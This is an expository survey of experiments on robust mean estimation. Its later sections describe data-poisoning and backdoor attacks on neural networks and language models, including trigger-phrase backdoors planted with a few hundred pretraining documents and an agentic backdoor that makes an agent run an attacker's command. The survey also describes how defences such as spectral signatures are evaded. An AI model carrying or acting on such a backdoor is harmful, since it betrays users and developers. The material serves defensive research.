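Simulations can measure a method's error and running time on a given dataset. The guarantees so far leave open whether that error is 0.1 or 10, and whether the method finishes in a second or an hour. Researchers choose the true mean, draw clean points around it, add corruption of their own design and measure how far each estimate is from the true mean. This can also expose failures on samples too small for a theorem to apply. Unlike a proof, which covers all attacks, a simulation covers only those that researchers thought to try.

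### The first experiments

In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, first presented in 2017, Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2018) tested the filter on Gaussian data with 10% corruption in 100 to 400 dimensions. They used 1,000 data points per dimension (400,000 for d = 400), so the ordinary sampling error was only about 0.03. They knew of no earlier experiments that compared the many approaches to robust estimation.

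The attack mixed subtle outliers with conspicuous ones. Half of the outliers were randomly either equal to the true mean or 1 below it in each coordinate. The other half were 1 below it in nearly every coordinate, but many were 11 above it in the first. At d = 400 this mixture moves the sample mean by about 1.5. The errors of the sample mean, simple pruning, the geometric median and a method based on random subsets all grew with the dimension. The filter's error was almost the same as the error from averaging only the clean points, and the method of Lai, Rao and Vempala had the next smallest error.

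The filter worked this well only after some adjustment. A direct implementation removed no outliers at all in many realistic cases, because several of its steps were too conservative. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore measured deviations from the median of the projected points instead of their mean. They also tuned the cut-off automatically until the filter removed between 0.5 and 1.5 times the expected number of outliers. This tuning requires a good estimate of ε, which they had because they had added the outliers.

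Dong and colleagues tested their entropy scores in 128 dimensions with 20% outliers, which they spread over several perpendicular directions. These scores separated outliers from clean points better than scores along the top eigenvector did, and the advantage grew with the number of directions. However, the outliers lay symmetrically on both sides of the mean, so they would hardly have shifted the average. The experiment did not measure how accurately the method estimates a mean.

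### As many dimensions as data points

Anderson and Phillips (2025) ran the largest comparison so far. Their standard dataset has 500 points in 500 dimensions, with 10% corruption, and they averaged most results over five runs. The theory of the filter for Gaussian data requires about d/ε² = 50,000 points, a hundred times as many.

The tests covered the main efficient methods for data with a clean majority: the filter, entropy scoring, gradient descent, the method of Lai, Rao and Vempala, and a semidefinite program that keeps as much weight as possible while limiting the largest variance. They also covered simpler estimators. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values of each coordinate. The median of means splits the data into ten chunks, averages each chunk and takes the coordinate-wise median of the averages. A third estimator makes a rough estimate of the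 mean and then discards the points furthest from it.

The table gives errors and running times for a simple attack on Gaussian data. "Original" and "corrected" refer to the variance limit each method uses, usually to determine when to stop. The last row gives √(d/n), the error expected from averaging only the clean points, where n is the number of clean points (450 and 180).

| Method | Error, 500 points | Error, 200 points | Seconds, 500 points |
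|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 2.47 | 2.74 | 0.0002 |
| Lai, Rao and Vempala | 1.14 | 1.76 | 0.81 |
| Gradient descent | 1.08 | 1.68 | 82 |
| Filter, original | 13.49 | 17.06 | 0.48 |
| Filter, corrected | 1.07 | 1.69 | 0.20 |
| Entropy scoring, original | 20.81 | 20.88 | 2.70 |
| Entropy scoring, corrected | 1.04 | 1.70 | 0.71 |
| Semidefinite program, original | 1.62 | 5.62 | 1,077 |
| Semidefinite program, corrected | 1.17 | 1.67 | 1,183 |
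| Clean points only (expected) | 1.05 | 1.67 | – |

The sample mean's error is consistent with the familiar attack that places a tight cluster of outliers at distance √d from μ. The outliers shift the mean by 2.24, and sampling error raises the total error to about 2.43.

With the corrected threshold, entropy scoring has an error of 1.04, about the same as the 1.05 obtained when the 50 outliers are known in advance. The small difference is due to chance, since the results varied by about 0.03 from run to run.

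The same variation makes the good methods hard to rank. The squares of independent errors add, so with a sampling error of 1.05, a method with an error of 0.1 from corruption would have a total error of 1.06, and one with 0.2 would have 1.07. Tests at this sample size are good for finding large failures, but they cannot show whether a method's error grows like ε or like ε√log(1/ε). The 2017 experiments, with their sampling error of 0.03, were better suited to distinguishing those rates.

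### Why the original filters failed

The original filter and the original entropy scoring did far worse than the plain sample mean. The cause was the stopping threshold. Both methods remove points until the largest variance in any direction falls below

1 + 3ε·log(1/ε),

which is 1.69 for ε = 0.1. This makes sense for a very large clean sample, whose variance is close to 1 in every direction. In a small sample, the largest variance is about

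(1 + √(d/n))²,

or 4 when n = d. Even perfectly clean data therefore fail the test. The algorithm starts removing clean points, which makes n smaller and the largest variance higher. By the time 100 points remain, the expected value is 10.5. Anderson and Phillips found that the pruning continued until very few points were left. An average of three clean points would be about 13 from μ and a single point about 22, so errors of 13.49 and 20.81 are what one would expect from so few.

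The correction replaces the threshold with

(1 + √(d/n) + 10/√n)².

The last term allows for random variation in the sample. A clean Gaussian sample exceeds this threshold with probability below 1 in 10,000 when d is at most 16n, by a bound that Anderson and Phillips derive from random matrix theory. For n = d = 500, the threshold is 6.0. The outlier cluster raises the variance in its direction to more than 45, so the filter still detects it. The 450 clean points have a largest variance of about 4.2, so they pass.

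With enough data, the original versions abruptly start to work and match the corrected ones. For d = 500 and ε = 0.1, clean data pass the old test once n reaches about 5,500. The original filter started to work at roughly the sample size at which clean data start to pass, and the original entropy scoring needed much less data.

The failure does not contradict any theorem, since the error bound that Dong and colleagues proved for entropy scoring contains the term √(d/n). Dong and colleagues did not give the constants in their stopping threshold, so Anderson and Phillips used the filter's threshold for the "original" version. The error of 20.81 is therefore specific to this implementation, but a user could realistically make the same mistake, because running the method requires choosing a threshold.

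### Running times

These times come from a 2022 MacBook Air. The corrected filter took 0.2 seconds, about a thousand times as long as the sample mean but still negligible for most purposes. Gradient descent took 82 seconds for 15 steps. The semidefinite program, though it runs in polynomial time, took about 18 minutes, nearly 6,000 times as long as the corrected filter, and was no more accurate. Anderson and Phillips left it out of their other experiments because it was so slow.

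Entropy scoring was slower than the filter in the study, although it has a better proven running time. Dong and colleagues designed it for outliers that lie in many perpendicular directions, and none of the attacks tested placed outliers this way.

### Other attacks

Anderson and Phillips also repeated the 2017 attack and tried two clusters at an angle of 75°, outliers distributed uniformly in every coordinate, and very distant outliers at 10 or 20 times √d. The corrected filter, corrected entropy scoring, gradient descent and the method of Lai, Rao and Vempala did best throughout, and usually came close to the average of the clean points. Lai, Rao and Vempala's method got worse when there were many distant outliers, but deleting the obvious ones first fixed this.

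The simple estimators mostly did no better than the sample mean against the subtle attacks. The exception was the median of means, which came close to the best methods when the sample was large and the corruption was around 10%. This is probably an artefact of how the data were split into chunks. If the points are assigned to the ten chunks at random, about a tenth of each chunk is outliers, so all ten averages shift by about 2.24, and so does their median. The method can succeed only if the outliers are concentrated in a few chunks. For example, a program that appends the outliers to the end of the dataset and then splits it in order would put them all in the last chunk. The method's other results fit this explanation, since it got worse at higher corruption levels and never beat the sample mean when the adversary only deleted points.

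When the adversary only deleted the most extreme points in some direction, no estimator improved on the sample mean. Such deletions do little damage. At n = d = 500, they shift the sample mean by about 0.195, which raises the total error from 1.05 to 1.07.

### Clean data that are not standard Gaussian

The corrected threshold assumes that the clean variance is 1 in every direction. When the researchers treated the variance as unknown, they first rescaled the data by an estimate of the average variance. This worked for Gaussian data with a standard deviation of 5 in every direction, although the filter lost some accuracy. A robust estimate of the variance was riskier than the ordinary one because it was often too low. The rescaled clean data then looked too spread out, and the filters again pruned without stopping.

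Clean data from Laplace and Poisson distributions gave nearly the same results as Gaussian data. With a heavy-tailed t-distribution, the best methods were more accurate than the average of the clean points, because removing extreme values helps when the clean data also contain them.

A mixture of three Gaussians was harder to handle. The three centres had every coordinate equal to −1, 0 and 1 respectively, and all three groups counted as clean. In 500 dimensions the neighbouring centres are 22.4 apart, so the clean variance along the line through them is about 334. Even after rescaling it is about 200, far above any threshold of the kind used here. Entropy scoring's error became irregular, and the filter and gradient descent did worse as corruption increased. Anderson and Phillips suggest that the methods may have removed an entire clean group.

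The researchers also chose the settings of several methods by comparing results on four of the test distributions. The choice could matter a lot. Gradient descent did much worse on the 2017 attack with 10 steps than with 15, although with 10 steps it was among the best on the others. Nobody can tune a method this way on real data, because the true mean is unknown.

### An attack that the corrected filter misses

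Good results on a set of attacks don't rule out a worse attack. For example, with n = d = 500 again, the outliers could imitate the clean data exactly, except that their centre is 6 away from μ instead of 22.4. They would shift the mean by 0.6. The largest variance would then be about 5.5, by a standard formula for sample covariance matrices. This is below the corrected threshold of 6.0, so the filter would remove nothing and return the sample mean, with an error of about 1.17 instead of 1.05.

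The loss is modest here because most of the error is sampling error. With 50,000 points the corrected threshold falls to 1.31, and outliers centred 1.6 from μ can still pass. They shift the mean by 0.16, which is more than the sampling error of 0.1 and roughly doubles the total error. The shift is close to the 0.14 that no method can avoid at 10% corruption, so a better threshold could not reduce the error much under this attack. Ruling out more damaging attacks would require a proof.

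### When clean data are a minority

Dmitriev and colleagues ran the most detailed tests of list-decoding, though they call them preliminary. They simulated small clusters among many outliers, using 10,000 points in 100 dimensions. Seven true Gaussian clusters each held between 2% and 30% of the data, with centres at least 40 apart, and outliers made up 12%. The smallest cluster had 200 points, compared with 1,200 outliers.

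They tried three attacks:

- three fake clusters near the smallest real one, each twice its size
- three fake clusters in a line leading away from the smallest real one, each stretched along the line
- outliers drawn from a single broad Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as all the clean data together.

The researchers ran their two-stage algorithm with a simplified version of the almost-linear multifilter from 2021 as its list-decoding step, and compared it with that multifilter alone. They also compared it with ordinary k-means, a robust variant of k-means, and DBSCAN, which forms clusters from points with many close neighbours. None of these three has a guarantee for this problem. They measured the distance from each real mean to the nearest candidate and took the largest of the seven distances as the error.

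With lists of equal length, the two-stage algorithm had a clearly smaller error than the multifilter alone. It also did better than both versions of k-means and about as well as DBSCAN. The ranking was similar when the researchers fixed the error and compared how many candidates each method needed. The algorithm still performed well when they replaced the Gaussian clusters with heavy-tailed ones, although its list-decoding step assumes Gaussian data.

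The comparison used the list size that the two-stage algorithm returned most often, which was 7 or 10. Ten is the number of visible clusters when three are fake. The test had fewer and larger fake clusters than the worst case, in which an adversary splits the same outliers into six copies of the smallest cluster and any reliable list needs 7 + 6 = 13 candidates.

Another experiment tested the theory's prediction about large clusters. Three real clusters contained 20%, 20% and 4.5% of the 22,650 data points, and more than half of the points were outliers. The researchers lowered the assumed minimum share from 20% to 2%. For a cluster with 20% of the data, the two-stage algorithm's error stayed roughly constant, while the error of the multifilter alone increased. The multifilter's list also grew much more than the two-stage algorithm's.

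These results depend on careful tuning. The two-stage algorithm has seven parameters, and Dmitriev and colleagues compared about 250 combinations for their setup before running the tests. They also tuned the competitors, trying, for example, 100 distance settings for DBSCAN. They repeated each setting 100 times but used one fixed dataset per attack, so the repetitions measure variation from the algorithms' own random choices, not variation between datasets.

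The implementation is also still slow, although the algorithm's running time is almost linear in theory. The experiment for one attack took about five minutes on a cluster with 128 processor cores, most of it spent on the list-decoding step. The dataset contains only a million numbers, and k-means and DBSCAN process it quickly.

### Few other implementations

Published implementations of list-decodable mean estimation are rare. Diakonikolas and colleagues aimed to make their 2020 multifilter practical, but no one has yet compared list-decoding algorithms as broadly as Anderson and Phillips compared algorithms for a clean majority. We therefore don't know how list-decoding algorithms rank in practice, or whether their thresholds have similar problems with small samples.

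*LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of a list to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. If most participants are malicious, no way of combining their updates is safe, so the server keeps a list of q models. In each round, it picks one model and one participant at random and adds the participant's updated version of that model to the list. All participants then each vote for one of the q + 1 models, and the server drops the one with the fewest votes.

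If 30% of the participants are honest and agree on the best model, a list of three is enough. With four models in the vote, the one in last place has at most 25% of the votes, so the honest participants' choice is never eliminated. In general, the list length q must be at least 1 divided by the honest share, rounded down, which is the same minimum as for a list of means. In Liu and colleagues' tests on image classification, the method withstood a malicious majority under various attacks. However, their honest participants can check every model against their own clean data, which a statistician with a single corrupted sample cannot do.

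## Tests on real data and poisoned training sets

On simulated Gaussian data, the best methods came close to the average of the clean points. Real data follow no textbook distribution, and nobody knows their true mean, so researchers take a dataset they trust, treat its average as the true mean, and mix in points from another source.

### A map of Europe and an average face

An early test used genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. A 2008 study had projected these data onto their two directions of largest variance, and the plot resembled a map of Europe. In 2017, Diakonikolas and colleagues took a 20-dimensional version of the data and added artificial outliers, which made the map unrecognisable. Deleting distant points did not restore it, but a version of the filter for covariance matrices, which checks for excess fourth moments instead of excess variance, recovered most of it. Of the other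 methods they tried, only the one by Lai, Rao and Vempala produced a recognisable map.

The filter removed some real people too, mainly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset came from Turkey, and a method that relies on a clean majority cannot distinguish such a small group from contamination. The researchers compared the maps by eye, so the test gives no error figures.

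In *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions via ℓ0 Minimization*, Liu, Deshmukh and Veeravalli (2020) measured errors on photographs of faces. Their clean data were 100 frontal portraits with neutral expressions. They added 40 outliers, which showed turned heads or upside-down smiling faces, so ε = 0.29. Each photograph has 1,080 pixels, so d = 1,080. The sample mean was 667 away from the average clean face, the coordinate-wise median 250, entropy scoring 234 and the filter 228. Their method, which looks for the smallest set of points whose removal brings the variance below a limit, had an error of 18. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, that is about half a level per pixel, compared with 7 levels for the filter.

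This lead may not carry over to other data. In Anderson and Phillips's simulations, the slow semidefinite program, which comes from the same three researchers and uses the same idea, was no more accurate than the corrected filter.

### One word with two meanings

Anderson and Phillips also tested mean estimation on word embeddings from language models. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that represents a word and depends on the surrounding sentence. They used ChatGPT to generate 400 sentences in which "field" means open land and 400 in which it means a branch of study. Four models (MiniLM, T5, BERT and ALBERT) produced embeddings of "field" with 384 to 768 dimensions. The goal was to estimate the average embedding from the land sentences. Each test dataset had 400 points, of which 0 to 45% came from the study sentences.

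Entropy scoring nearly matched the average of the clean points on all four models, at every level of corruption. The filter failed badly on all of them, even with the corrected threshold. Among the simple methods, discarding the points furthest from a rough estimate worked about as well as entropy scoring on three of the models, and the median of means always beat the sample mean.

The filter fails because its threshold is set for clean data with variance 1 in every direction, and rescaling the data, as in the simulations, corrects only the average variance. For example, if 10 of 768 directions have variance 30 and the rest have variance 0.62, the average is already 1 and rescaling changes nothing. The corrected threshold for 400 points is about 8.3, so clean data fail the test and the filter starts to delete them. The filter also did clearly worse than the sample mean when there were no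 study sentences, which supports this explanation.

Entropy scoring uses the same threshold and has the same problem. Without early halting, it was also significantly worse than the average of the clean points. Early halting stops the deletions once the algorithm has removed more than twice the assumed corrupted fraction, or about 20% of the data at 10% corruption. Entropy scoring succeeded with this rule, but the filter barely improved. The rule limits how many points an algorithm deletes, but the algorithm must still delete the right ones first. The filter scores points only along the direction of largest variance, which in embeddings may reflect ordinary differences between clean sentences, while entropy scoring combines many directions. Anderson and Phillips also tried other deletion rules with the filter's scores, and none meaningfully reduced its error on corrupted data.

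Images gave similar results. On 1,000 pictures, with cats as the clean data and dogs as the corruption, entropy scoring with early halting nearly matched the clean average of the 2,048-dimensional embeddings. On 100 pleasant and unpleasant words, with embeddings that ignore context, it beat the sample mean but did not match the clean average. The simple methods lost much of their advantage on the words. Even with far more images than dimensions, the filter did not clearly beat the sample mean at 10% corruption. Only entropy scoring and the median of means did.

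These tests favoured the algorithms, because they were given the true fraction of corrupted data and nobody had chosen the dogs or the study sentences to make them fail.

### Spectral signatures

Someone who poisons a training set chooses the bad examples to mislead the learner. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, to some training images and gives them a false label. The trained network assigns that label to any image with the trigger and classifies other images normally.

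Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, applied the idea behind the filter to this problem:

1. Train the network on the whole dataset, including any poisoned examples.
2. For each label, collect the network's internal representations of the examples with that label, and subtract their mean. A representation is the list of numbers that a late layer computes for an example.
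3. Find the direction in which these representations vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the mean in that direction, and delete the examples with the highest scores.
5. Train the network again on the rest.

The patch is a strong clue to the label, so training should amplify it in the representations and shift the poisoned examples in a common direction. If the shift is large enough relative to the variance, theorems from robust statistics guarantee that step 4 can separate the two groups. No theorem guarantees that a network trained on poisoned data will produce such a shift, but Tran and colleagues gave evidence that it does in experiments on images.

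The method also has a harder task than the filter. A group of poisoned examples shifted by 10 raises the variance by 9 at ε = 0.1 but by only 0.1 at ε = 0.001, which is easy to miss. Missing these examples is harmless in mean estimation, because they shift the mean by only 0.01, but a backdoor may still work if the defence misses a few examples. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), attacks on models of computer code always succeeded with 1% of the training data poisoned.

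A more basic weakness is that the network learns its representations from the poisoned data. An attacker can choose examples that distort the representations until poisoned and clean examples lie in the same region. No direction then has excess variance, so the method cannot detect the poisoned examples. In April 2026, Hopkins and colleagues described defending against such attacks as an open problem.

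### How the defence performs against newer attacks

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) gave early evidence of this weakness. It tested spectral signatures on sets of 800 images plus 100 poisoned ones. The defence was given the class that contained the poison and could flag 135 images. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and about half in its best case.

Recent results are no better. *CatBack* (2025) presents an attack on tabular data against which spectral signatures failed in more than 75% of the cases tested. Against the image attack in *Checkerboard* (2026), the defence caught none of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 15% of the clean ones on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Deleting the flagged images would increase the poisoned share of the training set, for example from 1% to 1.2%.

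Researchers who propose an attack have a reason to report the defences it beats, so these papers may overstate how often spectral signatures fail. But the method can also fail against attacks not designed to evade it. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports such a case with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Spectral signatures scored a randomly chosen poisoned image higher than a randomly chosen clean one only 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second defence, which clusters the representations, found none of the poisoned images.

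Other defences have similar problems. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, found that results varied widely between datasets and that most defences were fragile on large image collections, even at low poisoning rates. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoned training data for language models that can survive filtering, including in tests where the defender knew the exact attack. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) does prove a bound on the share of poisoned examples that its method misses, but the share of clean examples it wrongly flags has to be measured experimentally.

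### When a few hundred documents are enough

Language models are trained on text that anyone can publish on the web, so an attacker may control a tiny fraction of an enormous dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added poisoned documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

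*SilentCall* (2026) found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. In 161 runs, the effect of poisoning depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an agent. The trigger made the agent run a command of the attacker's choice on the user's computer. They poisoned only the initial web text and kept all later training data clean. The table shows results for a rare trigger phrase, with one training run at each poisoning rate. A prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

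| Source | Model and stage | Poisoned examples | Share of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion parameters, initial training | 100 | 0.00006% | no backdoor |
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion, initial training | 250 | 0.00016% | backdoor |
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million, initial training | 250 | 0.0035% | backdoor |
| *SilentCall* | 4 billion, fine-tuning | fewer than 750 | up to almost half | no backdoor |
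| *SilentCall* | 4 billion, fine-tuning | 1,000 or more | varied | backdoor in many runs |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion, after all training | 2,500 | 0.0005% | works on 1.4% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion, after all training | about 500,000 | 0.1% | works on 20% of prompts |

An ordinary file path was a far more effective trigger. At a share of 0.1%, it worked on 13% of prompts for the smallest model and 93% for the largest. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests.

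Guarantees stated in terms of the corrupted fraction give little protection here. A share of 0.00016% means ε = 0.0000016, and √ε is about 0.0013. By the theorems for bounded covariance, corruption on this scale can shift a robust mean by only about a thousandth of a standard deviation, ignoring constants. That guarantee applies to an average over all the data, but a backdoor affects only inputs that contain the trigger. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, every training document that contains it is poisoned, so the corrupted fraction of the data relevant to the trigger is 100%.

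The poison would not show up in the variance either, because at this ε the poisoned documents would have to lie about 790 standard deviations from the rest to raise the variance from 1 to 2. Adding clean data lowers ε, which makes mean estimation easier, but it did not stop the attacks by Souly and colleagues. However, they found that further training on clean data alone gradually weakened a backdoor.

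A filter for web text would have to catch nearly every poisoned document. If it removed 99.5% of the 500,000 in the last row of the table, 2,500 would remain, as many as in the row above. Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run. Getting poisoned text into a training set also seems feasible. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimate that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the final data. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into the data would take about 190,000 comments, which automated accounts could post.

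Some guarantees hold up to a fixed number of poisoned examples rather than a fixed share of the data. Suppose a developer splits the data into five parts by a fixed rule, trains a separate model on each part and lets the five models vote. Each poisoned example can affect only one model, so two poisoned examples cannot overturn a unanimous vote. This proof needs no assumption about representations. But to withstand 250 poisoned documents, the developer would need at least 501 models, each trained on about 0.2% of the data. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested a five-part ensemble, along with filters that removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, on poisoned data for malware detectors. In most cases, the attack remained about as successful as it was without these defenses.

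### Dishonest workers in distributed training

An attacker may also control some of the computers that train a model. In distributed training, a server sends the current model to many computers, called workers. Each worker computes an update from its own data, and the server applies the average of the updates. An attacker who controls a single worker can ruin this average.

Each update is a point in d-dimensional space, where d is the number of parameters, so the server can replace the average with a robust mean estimate. If the honest updates are independent draws with the same mean and variance at most σ² in every direction, the theorems for a clean majority apply to each round. The error due to corruption is then of order σ√ε, provided there are enough workers. For a million parameters and ε = 0.1, this can require d/ε, or ten million, workers. Fewer suffice if the updates vary mainly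 in a few directions. Workers with different kinds of data violate the assumption of a common mean, and the differences among their honest updates make malicious updates harder to detect.

With too few workers, shifts that are too small to detect in one round can add up over many. Suppose that 100 workers train a model with a million parameters, and that honest updates have variance 1 in every direction. Ten dishonest workers imitate honest updates but centre them 33 away from the true mean. This shifts the average by 3.3, which is negligible in one round because the sampling error is about 100. By a standard result on sample covariance matrices, the shift does not noticeably raise the largest variance, so the filter misses it. Over 10,000 rounds, the sampling error averages out to about 1, but the shift remains 3.3 if it is always in the same direction. A server that adds up each worker's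 updates over many rounds could detect this, as long as the same workers take part throughout.

Robust averaging also does not rule out backdoors, since an update can be close to the honest mean and still teach the model to respond to a rare trigger. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for federated learning, uses the spectral score to look for poisoned samples. Like the original method, it relies on the unproven assumption that a trigger shifts the representations of poisoned samples in a common direction.

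If most workers are dishonest, the server can compute a list of candidate updates in each round, but the number of possible models multiplies with every round. With 30% honest workers, each round needs at least three candidates, so following all of them for ten rounds would produce at least 3¹⁰ = 59,049 models. The server needs outside information to discard some along the way. LiD-FL gets this information from the honest participants' votes. Because LiD-FL never estimates a mean, its protection comes from the vote count rather than the theorems on list-decodable means.
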